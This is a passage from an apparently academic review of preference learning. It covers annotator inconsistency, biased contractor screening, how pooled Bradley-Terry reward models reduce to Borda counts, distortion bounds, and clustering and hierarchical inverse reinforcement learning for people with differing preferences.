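Repeated judgements give a more direct estimate of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged some pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their original preference had been slight.

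If a person has a stable preference and expresses it with probability p each time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to p = 0.8. Two people with identical preferences and this much noise would also agree 68% of the time. So disagreement between people is evidence of different preferences only if they agree with each other less often than they agree with themselves. Ten people are too few for a precise figure, and the amount of noise will vary between tasks, so a dataset needs measurements of both kinds of agreement on the same answers.

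*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both how consistent annotators were over time and how much they agreed with each other, although they rated how similar two texts were, not which they preferred. When annotators saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Yet agreement between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This pattern fits stable differences between people, though they may have differed more in how they used the scale than in what they noticed.

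People can be much less consistent about chatbots' answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 pairs (20%). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where the wording of similar requests varied more, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of pairs. One person rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one 100 and the other 0.

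Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences that the person had made up on the spot. They used the content of the exchange to classify each rating, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude. The distinction still matters because a person with no view about greetings adds noise, while someone torn between a balanced answer and a direct one may reveal something about both.

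Removing people who rate inconsistently can create a new bias. In PluriHarms, people with less consistent ratings also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency distorts the results. But someone who rates the harm of nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter might remove people for being lenient rather than careless.

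Consistent answers also don't show that two people are answering the same question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they may disagree every time even though they would want the same answer in the same situation. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they understand the instructions.

### Predicting what someone will choose next

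If people have stable preferences that differ, their past choices should improve predictions of their future ones. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) tested this with 8,167 Xbox users who played interactive stories for fun. At each point in a story, players usually chose one of four options for what should happen next. The researchers used the first 80% of each player's choices to predict the rest.

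Always predicting the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time. A method that looked for patterns across players' choices was right 37.7% of the time, and GPT-5, which saw the player's history, was right 34.2% of the time. Knowing the player therefore improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, even with the better method.

This is weak evidence that players differ, but it isn't strong evidence that they are alike. The dataset has 44,226 choices, about five per player, which leaves roughly four to learn from and one to predict. Players may also have chosen out of curiosity or deliberately tried something different, so even a strong preference for adventure might not show in their next choice. Community Alignment's longer histories should allow a better test.

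### Guessing what offends other people

When labellers have to judge on behalf of other people, their own preferences could enter the data. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) studied such judgements using 2,310 YouTube comments on US news videos. The 753 participants were Democrats, Republicans and independents in roughly equal numbers. About 20 people, including at least six from each group, rated how offensive they found each comment, then predicted how offensive members of the other two groups would find it.

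The table shows how accurately each group predicted what the other group found offensive. The number beside each figure is the agreement between the two groups' own reactions, which is how accurate the predictors would have been if they had reported their own reactions instead. For all the figures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Who predicted whom | General comments: prediction | General comments: own reaction | Abortion: prediction | Abortion: own reaction |
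|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Independents, Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Republicans, Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independents, Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Republicans, independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Democrats, independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

For general comments, people's predictions and their own reactions both average 0.39. People would have predicted just as well by assuming that everyone else reacted as they did. Projection could produce this result, but people may also have tried to take the other group's view and introduced as many errors as they removed.

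On abortion, people's predictions were less accurate than if they had projected completely. Independents and Republicans reacted fairly similarly to the comments, but neither group predicted the other well. They seem to have expected differences that weren't there. They also agreed closely (0.57) about what would offend Democrats, but were wrong. That shared error looks more like a stereotype than projection. On gun control, nearly all the figures are close to zero, so they can't distinguish between the explanations.

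Weerasooriya and colleagues didn't test projection directly, but they released each person's answers, so other researchers could test it without a new experiment. They could check whether people who find a comment offensive are more likely than others in their own party to predict that another party will too. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) returned to vicarious judgements, using *GRASP*'s measures of agreement. But agreement can mislead here. Democrats and independents agreed with each other about what offends Republicans (0.49) more than either group agreed with Republicans.

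### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

Researchers can also bring their own preferences into the data by hiring people who share them. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. It chose them partly for how well they recognised sensitive content, and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers first labelled a small amount of data themselves, then compared the candidates' labels with their own.

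Such a test can remove people with different preferences as well as careless people. Suppose 60% of applicants share the researchers' preferences and 40% have opposite preferences on controversial questions. The test has 20 comparisons, five of them controversial, and applicants need to match the researchers on at least 16. Everybody expresses their own preference 90% of the time, so all the applicants are equally careful. About 96% of those who share the researchers' preferences pass, compared with 11% of the others. The minority falls from 40% of the applicants to 7% of the people hired.

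On controversial questions, 58% of the applicants' choices would have matched the researchers', but 84% of the hired workers' choices will. The choices used to train the reward model will therefore strongly support the researchers' own view, even if nobody intends this and the model has no bias of its own.

The published figures don't show whether this happened at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that the screened workers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening didn't produce unusually high agreement. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and neither figure measures what rejected applicants would have chosen.

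The researchers' own judgement was not a very stable standard either. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the workers 77% of the time. After discussing the comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time. Discussion may have helped them notice mistakes or led some of them to adopt a colleague's preference.

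Other filters can narrow the range of views. The DICES researchers removed people who gave every conversation the same label, which usually suggests carelessness but could be someone's honest view. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to restore them to study that disagreement.

### People and answers missing from the data

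To test how much it matters who gets asked, Kirk and colleagues had random samples of people from the PRISM study pick one model for everyone, then measured how well it suited the rest. In the United States, models picked by 100 men suited the whole population less well than models picked by 100 representative people. Models picked by 100 white people suited the population better on average but suited non-white people worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

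Researchers can give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in a dataset, but not to groups that are missing from it. PRISM includes only English speakers who work on a crowdsourcing website, and they are disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment covers five countries, the 350-conversation part of DICES covers only Americans, and *Rushes* covers only members of an Xbox testing programme.

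Preference data can also lack the answers some people want. Developers usually ask a language model for several answers to a prompt and let people choose among them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that four such answers to an everyday prompt included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one with survival values 30% of the time. Someone who wanted a religious answer to a question about grief would often have to choose between secular ones. Their choice might show which tone they preferred, but not that they wanted a religious answer. The language model that writes the answers therefore limits what the learner can infer, even if people from every group choose among them.

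Asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values raised those figures to 60% and 53%. Four training methods could then learn either side of both contrasts. They had largely failed to do so from ordinary answers, even when 21 different models wrote them. Asking for diverse answers helps only with differences that the model can express when asked. Kirk and colleagues also limited most answers in PRISM to 50 words, so we can't tell from their data who would have preferred a long explanation.

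## Theory: what one reward function learns from people who disagree

Suppose a company collected comparisons from a perfectly representative group of people and showed them every answer any of them might want. A standard reward model would still have to give each answer a single score, even where people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents.

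They write a person's reward for an option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. Here z is which person is choosing, but it could also be the day of the week or the instructions a labeller received. The learner sees a but not z, so even from unlimited comparisons of a and b it can learn only p(a, b), the share of people who choose a over b. The resulting problems arise because the learner pools different people's choices, not because it projects its own preferences onto them.

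### A reward model counts wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by Borda count, an option's average chance of beating another option. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

The theorem follows from what training does to the scores. It adjusts them until, for every option a,

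Σ σ(rₐ − r꜀) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all the other options c. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a if it meets every other option once. The right side is the average number it gets in the data. A higher score means more predicted wins, so if a wins more often than b, it must end up with a higher score than b.

The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give any option any score. A real network has to generalise from some answers to others, so it may not follow the Borda count exactly.

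The result would be different if people could report their rewards as numbers. The learner could then use least-squares regression, which chooses the score for each option with the smallest average squared distance from the reports. That score is the mean of the reports, so the learner would rank options by how much people value them on average.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students a great deal.

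Some invented numbers show how this happens:

| Users | Share | Value of other content | Value of aid information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 2 |

If everyone picks what they value more, 80% of comparisons favour the other content. The Bradley-Terry model then scores that content ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the aid information, although the aid information has the higher average value. If the aid information were worth 1,000 to the poorer students instead of 10, the data would be the same.

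Noisy choices carry some information about how strong preferences are, because people with weak preferences make more mistakes. If everyone is noisily rational with β at 1, the other content's lead falls to 0.34. The lead would be 0.57 if the poorer students valued aid at only 1. But raising aid's value from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the lead, since at 10 they already choose it more than 99.99% of the time.

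Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. For each person, it replaces an option's value with the share of options the person likes less, counting ties as half. A person's favourite therefore counts the same however strongly they like it. *The Sign Estimator* similarly warns that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

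The averages in the table assume that one person's 10 and another person's 1 are on the same scale. If we rescaled everyone's values to run from 0 to 1, the other content would win by 0.8 to 0.2, which matches the comparisons. Choices alone can't show which scale is right. Even noisy choices would do so only if the learner assumed that people who hesitate equally also care equally. There are good reasons to think that paying for college matters more than a slightly less relevant page, but they come from outside the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

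Even if we accept a common scale, comparisons can't always show which option has the higher average value. Suppose mild stew is worth 0 to everyone, and hot stew is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. Hot stew then averages 1. If those halves valued it at 1 and −3 instead, it would average −1. People split evenly between the stews in both cases, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in at least one.

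### A majority can win every contest and still lose

It might seem that pooling goes wrong only when a mild majority outvotes a minority with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair. Their numbers could describe three dinners:

| Share of people | Chilli stew | Lentil curry | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
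| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average chance of beating another dinner | 60% | 65% | 25% |

People choose the stew over the curry 60% of the time, the stew over the pasta 60% of the time, and the curry over the pasta 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores the curry at about 1.17, the stew at 1.03 and the pasta at 0. The curry ranks first because people choose it over the pasta so often. If the pasta weren't an option, the stew would rank first.

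These percentages are almost the same as those in Xing's example of uneven attention, so they can't show whether people differ or whether some merits are harder to notice.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains more generally what the fitted scores mean. The data contain one probability for each pair that people compared. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these probabilities only if the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c equal the odds of a over c. For the dinners, the odds are 1.5 for stew over curry and 9 for curry over pasta. The stew should therefore beat the pasta with odds of 13.5, or 93% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

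When no set of scores fits the data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to it by KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The ranking therefore depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If people compare stew with curry more than one and a half times as often as they compare either with pasta, stew moves into first place, although nobody's preferences have changed.

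### A reason to misreport

Anyone who knows that the learner counts wins may be able to get a better result by lying. Suppose 51 people rank stew first, curry second and pasta third, and 49 rank curry first, stew second and pasta third. If everyone is honest, stew wins 75.5% of its comparisons on average and curry wins 74.5%. Now suppose three of the people who rank curry first claim to prefer pasta to stew. Stew's average falls to 74%, so curry ranks first.

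Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness of the Borda count is well known in voting theory. To exploit it, people need some idea of what others will say and which options will appear. Workers who earn a fixed fee have little reason to try, but an organised group of users might. Asking for numerical ratings wouldn't remove the incentive, because people could exaggerate their ratings. Comparisons at least limit how much anyone can exaggerate.

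### What a small group loses

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies how far a pooled reward function is from the one that would suit a particular group. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers 90% of the time, and the other 20% prefer it 20% of the time. The pooled figure is 76%, which is 14 points from the majority's and 56 from the minority's. Each group's distance from the pooled figure is the gap between the two groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population.

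They turn this into a lower bound on the error in the reward function's parameters:

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D

Here φ is the parameters of the pooled reward function, and φᵤ is the parameters that fit group u. The group makes up a share ηᵤ of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the features that describe an answer. A second theorem shows that a language model trained on the pooled reward must also serve the group less well than one trained for that group alone. The guaranteed loss is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups.

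Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that pooling is worse than other ways of building a shared model, because no single model can be best for each of two groups that want opposite things. The same limit applies to the method they propose instead, which trains one model to do as well as it can for the worst-off group.

Their experiments show how quickly a reward model can get worse at predicting a group's choices as that group becomes a minority. GPT-4 played users from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the second group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the second group stayed around 72%. A developer who tested the last model on users in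 the same ten-to-one mix would see an overall accuracy of 69%, the same as with equal groups, and might not notice the problem.

### How much average value pooling can lose

A fairer test is to compare a shared model with the best shared model that anyone could build. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as

highest achievable average value / average value achieved

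for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable value. They assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that everyone is noisily rational with the same β.

If nothing limits how far training can change the language model, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then at most L², where

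L = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When each person supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below L.

| β | Unavoidable distortion (L) | Upper limit for RLHF (L²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as people choose more reliably, because the learner infers how much they care from how often they make mistakes. When β is 10, someone picks the better option over 99% of the time whether the difference in value is 0.5 or 1, so the learner can hardly tell the two apart.

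The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5, and about 2.5% of people value one special dish at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values it at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's reliable choices exactly balance the majority's near-random ones, so every pair of dishes splits people 50–50. The average value is about 0.025 for the special dish and about 0.01 for the others, but the data don't show which dish is special.

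Gölz and colleagues show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion, L. It replaces the single score with a way of choosing answers, at random if necessary, that no alternative beats more than half the time. Among the three dinners, it would pick the stew, which beats both of the others.

RLHF can do much worse when a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Suppose β is 5 and people's values for three other dinners are as follows:

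| Share of people | Roast | Soup | Very hot curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The curry beats the roast 5.6% of the time, because a few people love it, and the soup beats the roast 4.2% of the time. In a direct comparison, 69% of people would choose the soup over the curry. But if the data contain a hundred comparisons with the roast for every direct one, the reward model will score the curry above the soup. This does no harm while the roast is available, because the roast scores highest. If the starting model almost never suggests a roast, though, the penalty may in effect limit the choice to the curry and the soup. Training then favours the curry, even though its average value is 0.05 and the soup's is 0.19.

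In constructions of this kind, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if the developer pairs answers in certain ways. The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

These are worst-case results, so we can infer little from them about how much value a typical chatbot loses. The exponential result also requires comparisons involving answers very different from those the starting model gives. Developers often compare answers drawn from the starting model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case.

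### Finding the types of people in anonymous data

Given the different preferences in a population and how common each is, a learner could fit a separate reward function to each type of person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that a learner generally can't infer this distribution from one comparison per person, even with infinitely many people.

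Suppose half the population likes heat and the other half dislikes it equally strongly. If x is how much more the first half values the hotter of two dishes, the share of people who choose it is

½σ(x) + ½σ(−x) = ½

for any x. Every pair of dishes splits people evenly, which is also what would happen if nobody cared about heat at all.

Offering three dishes can reveal the difference. Let mild, medium and hot stew have heat levels of −1, 0 and 1, and let each person's reward be a weight w times the heat. The last three columns show how many people choose each dish when they see all three:

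| Population | Any pair | Mild | Medium | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has w = 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half have w = 1, half w = −1 | 50–50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Half have w = 2, half w = −2 | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

People who love heat and people who hate it both tend to avoid the medium stew, so the share of people who choose it shows how strongly the population is divided. Measuring this only requires each person to name a favourite, not rank all three.

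The economists Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2012. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the options vary enough in those features, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare. It also requires people's preferences to be unrelated to the options they see. This last condition can fail when people choose their own topics, as they did in PRISM, because their choice may depend on what kind of person they are.

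Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, and the learner had to infer the types and train a language model for each. When people chose between two options, the best models for the two opposite types predicted those types' choices correctly 52% and 55% of the time. When people chose among three, both figures rose to 58%, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the types already known reached 71% to 77%, so adding a third option closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the improvement may have come simply from the extra information in a choice among three.

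Chidambaram and colleagues also show that pairs of answers are enough if each person compares many varied pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a recent review, therefore overstates the theorem when it says that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Using pairs is still impractical for a detailed reward function, because the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of weights in the function.

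Even two comparisons per person help if the learner knows that the same person made both. In the heat example, if nobody cares about heat, 25% of people choose the hotter dish both times. If half have a weight of 2 and half −2, and the dishes are one level apart, 40% do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how widely people's preferences vary, but that linked pairs of answers make this possible.

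An even split may also come from people who have no preference but must choose anyway. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when comparisons can distinguish such indifference from lasting differences between people. A simple "no preference" button would collect some of the missing information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such decisions, along with the instructions people get and the answers they see, as "ballot design".

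### The case for pooling

Pooling takes less work because a developer needs only one reward model and doesn't have to record who made each comparison. Leaving out that record also protects people's privacy. Pooling works well where people want the same thing, and the PRISM participants mostly agreed that accuracy and fluency matter.

Some disagreement is harmless too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks options by their average value if people's deviations from the average are independent noise with the same spread for every option. The student-aid example breaks this condition because people's values for aid information lie 8 above the average or 2 below it, while values for other content lie within 1 of the average. Controversial topics probably break it too, because they tend to include some options that people love or hate and others that few people feel strongly about.

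Many systems also have to serve everybody at once. Ruth and Omar can't have separate stews if there is only one pot, and a chatbot has to answer a new user before it knows anything about them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single model should aim for the average reward across types of user, but finding that average takes information about who made each comparison. Without that information, a developer can still choose how to combine the comparisons. Among rules that give points for each place in a person's ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one that a learner can compute from pairwise percentages. A learner can also use those percentages to apply other kinds of rule, such as counting how many rivals an option beats by a majority.

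The average isn't obviously the right target. Among the three dinners in the first example, the stew has the highest average value, but 40% of people value it at 0. The Borda count picks the curry, which 90% of people prefer to pasta and nobody values below 1. The rule that Chakraborty and colleagues favour, which maximises value for the worst-off group, picks the pasta, because everyone values it at 2. Choosing between these rules is a normative decision, and a developer who fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons has chosen the Borda count, perhaps without realising it.

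## Tests of methods that infer several reward functions from demonstrations

A learner can use demonstrations to infer a separate reward function for each person, or each type of person, instead of choosing how to combine everyone's wishes. This requires data on which choices came from the same person. Each demonstration provides this because it is a series of choices by one person.

### Two drivers and an average that fits neither

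Ruth and Omar drive home on the same motorway. Each driver's reward is a weight times speed plus a weight times distance from other cars, where both features run from 0 to 1. Ruth's weights are 4 for speed and 0 for distance, and Omar's are 0 and 4. With β at 1, they make three equally common choices as follows:

| Choice | Ruth | Omar | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast, not slowly, on an empty road | 98% | 50% | 74% |
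| Moves to an emptier lane at the same speed | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Overtakes through a narrow gap instead of hanging back | 98% | 2% | 50% |

A method that fits a single reward function to both drivers infers a weight of about 1.05 for both speed and distance. These weights reproduce the pooled percentages in the last column exactly, so the problem isn't visible in them. But the weights describe a driver with two mild preferences who can't decide whether to overtake, while Ruth and Omar each have one strong preference and almost never hesitate. The weights are also lower than the true averages of 2, because the method treats the disagreement between the drivers as noise.

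Suppose a self-driving car can also overtake at a moderate speed with a moderate gap, which scores 0.6 on both features. The pooled reward function ranks this option highest, at 1.26 compared with 1.05 for the others, but Ruth would rather overtake at full speed and Omar would rather hang back.

The compromise is still sensible if the car doesn't know which of the two is on board, because the compromise has an average value of 2.4 to them, compared with 2 for either alternative. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) shows that a learner unsure which of several reward functions applies should maximise their average, weighted by how probable each one is. Once the car has good evidence that Ruth is on board, the weights shift towards her reward function and the car should overtake.

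### Sorting the drivers while learning what they want

To group drivers by what they want, a learner has to know their reward functions, and to estimate those from more than one drive it has to know the groups. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues get around this with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two problems:

1. Choose the number of clusters, and give each cluster j a random reward function θⱼ and a share ρⱼ of the population.
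2. For each demonstration i, calculate the probability that it belongs to each cluster: zᵢⱼ ∝ ρⱼ · P(demonstration i | θⱼ).
3. Refit each cluster's reward function by IRL, counting each demonstration in proportion to zᵢⱼ, and set each share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose the first cluster starts with weights of 1 for speed and 0 for distance, the second starts with the reverse, and each has half the population. A drive in which Ruth overtakes three times has a probability of 39% under the first cluster and 2% under the second, so there is a 95% chance that it belongs to the first. Refitting then raises the first cluster's weight on speed, and the drive fits that cluster even better in the next round.

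In a small grid with puddles, one simulated walker avoided the puddles and another ignored them. The researchers gave the algorithm 12 walks and allowed five clusters. Two of the clusters matched the two behaviors, and the other three were copies of these. When either walker could have produced a walk, the algorithm left it uncertain which cluster the walk belonged to.

They also tested the method on a simulated highway, where one person drove in four styles. The person avoided other cars in two styles and hit every car on purpose in the other two. In each pair, the person stayed on the road in one style and was willing to leave it in the other. The learner then saw a new drive in one of these styles. It earned more reward when it used the clusters than when it ignored the earlier drives or treated all the drives as one driver's. But a single person acted out all four styles, and real drivers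 rarely differ as much as someone who avoids crashes and someone who seeks them.

The method also assumes that everybody plans in the same way, so it may put a short-sighted driver in the wrong cluster.

### Letting the data set the number of clusters

The number of driver types is usually unknown. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) addresses this with a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a type the learner hasn't seen yet.

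The algorithm takes one drive at a time and proposes a cluster for it. The probability of proposing an existing cluster is proportional to the number of other drives in it, and that of proposing a new cluster is proportional to a constant α. If nine other drives are split six to three and α is 1, the algorithm proposes the larger cluster 60% of the time, the smaller one 30% and a new one 10%. A new cluster gets a reward function drawn at random from the prior. The algorithm accepts the move if the proposed reward function makes the drive at least as probable as the current one does. If it makes the drive only half as probable, the algorithm accepts the move half the time. It then adjusts each cluster's reward function to fit the drives in it, and repeats the process many times.

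Choi and Kim compared this with EM on a simulated highway with three types of driver and three short drives from each. The loss in the table is how much less true reward the best policy for the learned reward function gets than the best policy for the true one.

| Method | Average loss, drives used for learning | Loss, new drive | Clusters found (true number: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward function for each drive | 0.52 | 0.41 | none |
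| EM, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when its limit on the number of groups matched the true number of driver types. It often merged different drivers early on and couldn't separate them again, which gave much worse results than not grouping anyone. Wrongly assuming that people are alike can therefore give worse results than ignoring real similarities between them.

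Choi and Kim also used 12 recordings of the video game *Mario Bros*, three from each of four players. One player both collected coins and killed enemies, one preferred collecting coins and avoided killing enemies, one did the reverse, and one avoided both. The Dirichlet process grouped one of the coin collector's games with those of the player who did both. It also put one of the enemy killer's games in its own cluster, which they don't count as an error. EM with four clusters mixed up the first three players even after 100 restarts.

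*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) reports a similar test in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects. With two types of simulated walker, the program sorted all 20 walks correctly. With three types, it found the right number of clusters but scored 0.58 for sorting, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The grid had no blue objects, so the walker who liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and its walks looked much like those of another type. In a grid with all the relevant colours, the score was 0.48 because the walks still overlapped.

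Their results also show that the number of clusters depends on α and the number of rounds as well as the data. After 300 rounds, the program found three or four clusters for the two types, depending on α, and it needed 500 rounds to settle on two. Even perfect sorting didn't make the estimated weights clearly more accurate. The average error was 1.36, compared with 1.19 for a single reward function, although the 1.19 measures the distance to only the nearest type.

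### Replacing the learner's prior with one learned from people

Clusters suit a population with distinct types, but drivers may vary gradually, with most somewhere between Ruth and Omar. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstrator a separate reward function but assumes that all the functions come from one distribution, which the learner must also estimate.

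The model has three levels. A hyperprior describes what populations the learner considers possible. Each population is a distribution over reward functions, and each person's reward function is a draw from it. That person's behaviour depends on the reward function and a choice model. The simplest fitting algorithm draws many candidate populations from the hyperprior, draws a reward function for each demonstrator from each candidate, and gives more weight to candidates whose reward functions make everyone's behaviour probable.

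A simpler version with normal distributions shows how this affects projection. Suppose each driver has one number that measures how much more they value speed than distance. The learner's own number is 3, and the drivers' numbers average 0 with a variance of 4. One drive measures a driver's number with a noise variance of 4, and Omar's measurement is −2. If the learner's prior for Omar has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, it estimates his number at 0.5 and wrongly concludes that he slightly prefers speed.

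A hierarchical learner could also start by guessing that the population mean matches its own preference of 3, but give that guess a variance of 4. If it then sees one drive from each of 20 other drivers, and their readings average 0, its estimate of the population mean falls to about 0.3 and its estimate for Omar becomes −0.9. The learner's own preference now has little effect on the prior, even though Omar has supplied only one drive.

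Once the learner knows the population well, its estimate for a driver is

w × (average of the driver's readings) + (1 − w) × (population mean), where w = s² / (s² + σ²/n)

Here s² is the variance between drivers, σ² is the noise in one reading and n is the number of drives. With one drive and σ² at 4, w is 0.02 if s² is 0.1, so the learner pools the data from all drivers almost completely. If s² is 100, w is 0.96 and the learner relies almost entirely on the driver's own behaviour. The learner estimates s² from the demonstrations, so nobody has to specify in advance how similar people are.

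The prior still pulls estimates of unusual people's preferences towards everyone else's, and if most of the demonstrators are young men, it will mostly reflect the preferences of young men. It assumes that people somewhat resemble each other, rather than that they resemble the learner. Some personalised reward models apply the same idea to comparisons.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their hierarchical model on simulated tasks, with one 50-step demonstration per task. As they added tasks with different reward functions, the model's losses fell, while those of an earlier model that assumed a shared reward function slowly grew. The test favoured the hierarchical model because the researchers had drawn the reward functions from the same kind of hierarchy that it assumes.

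### Separating the task from personal style

People who want different things may still agree on the main goal. Ruth and Omar both want to get home. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward function behind style i as

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

where R₀ is the reward for the task, Sᵢ is the reward for the style and αᵢ sets how much the style matters. Behaviour can't determine this split, because adding something to R₀ and subtracting it from every αᵢSᵢ leaves each total unchanged. The method therefore penalises large style rewards, which pushes whatever the styles have in common into R₀. This is a normative assumption. If every driver in the data speeds, speeding becomes part of the task.

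In one simulation, controllers kept a pendulum upright on a moving cart in 20 different styles, such as leaning it left or right. The method's inferred task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that fitted one reward function to all the styles. The gap was much smaller for a one-legged robot with only two styles of moving forward, hopping and crawling, where the correlation was 0.943 for the method and 0.89 for the baseline. The method also recovered the pendulum's style rewards better than separate training on each style did, with an average correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.64.

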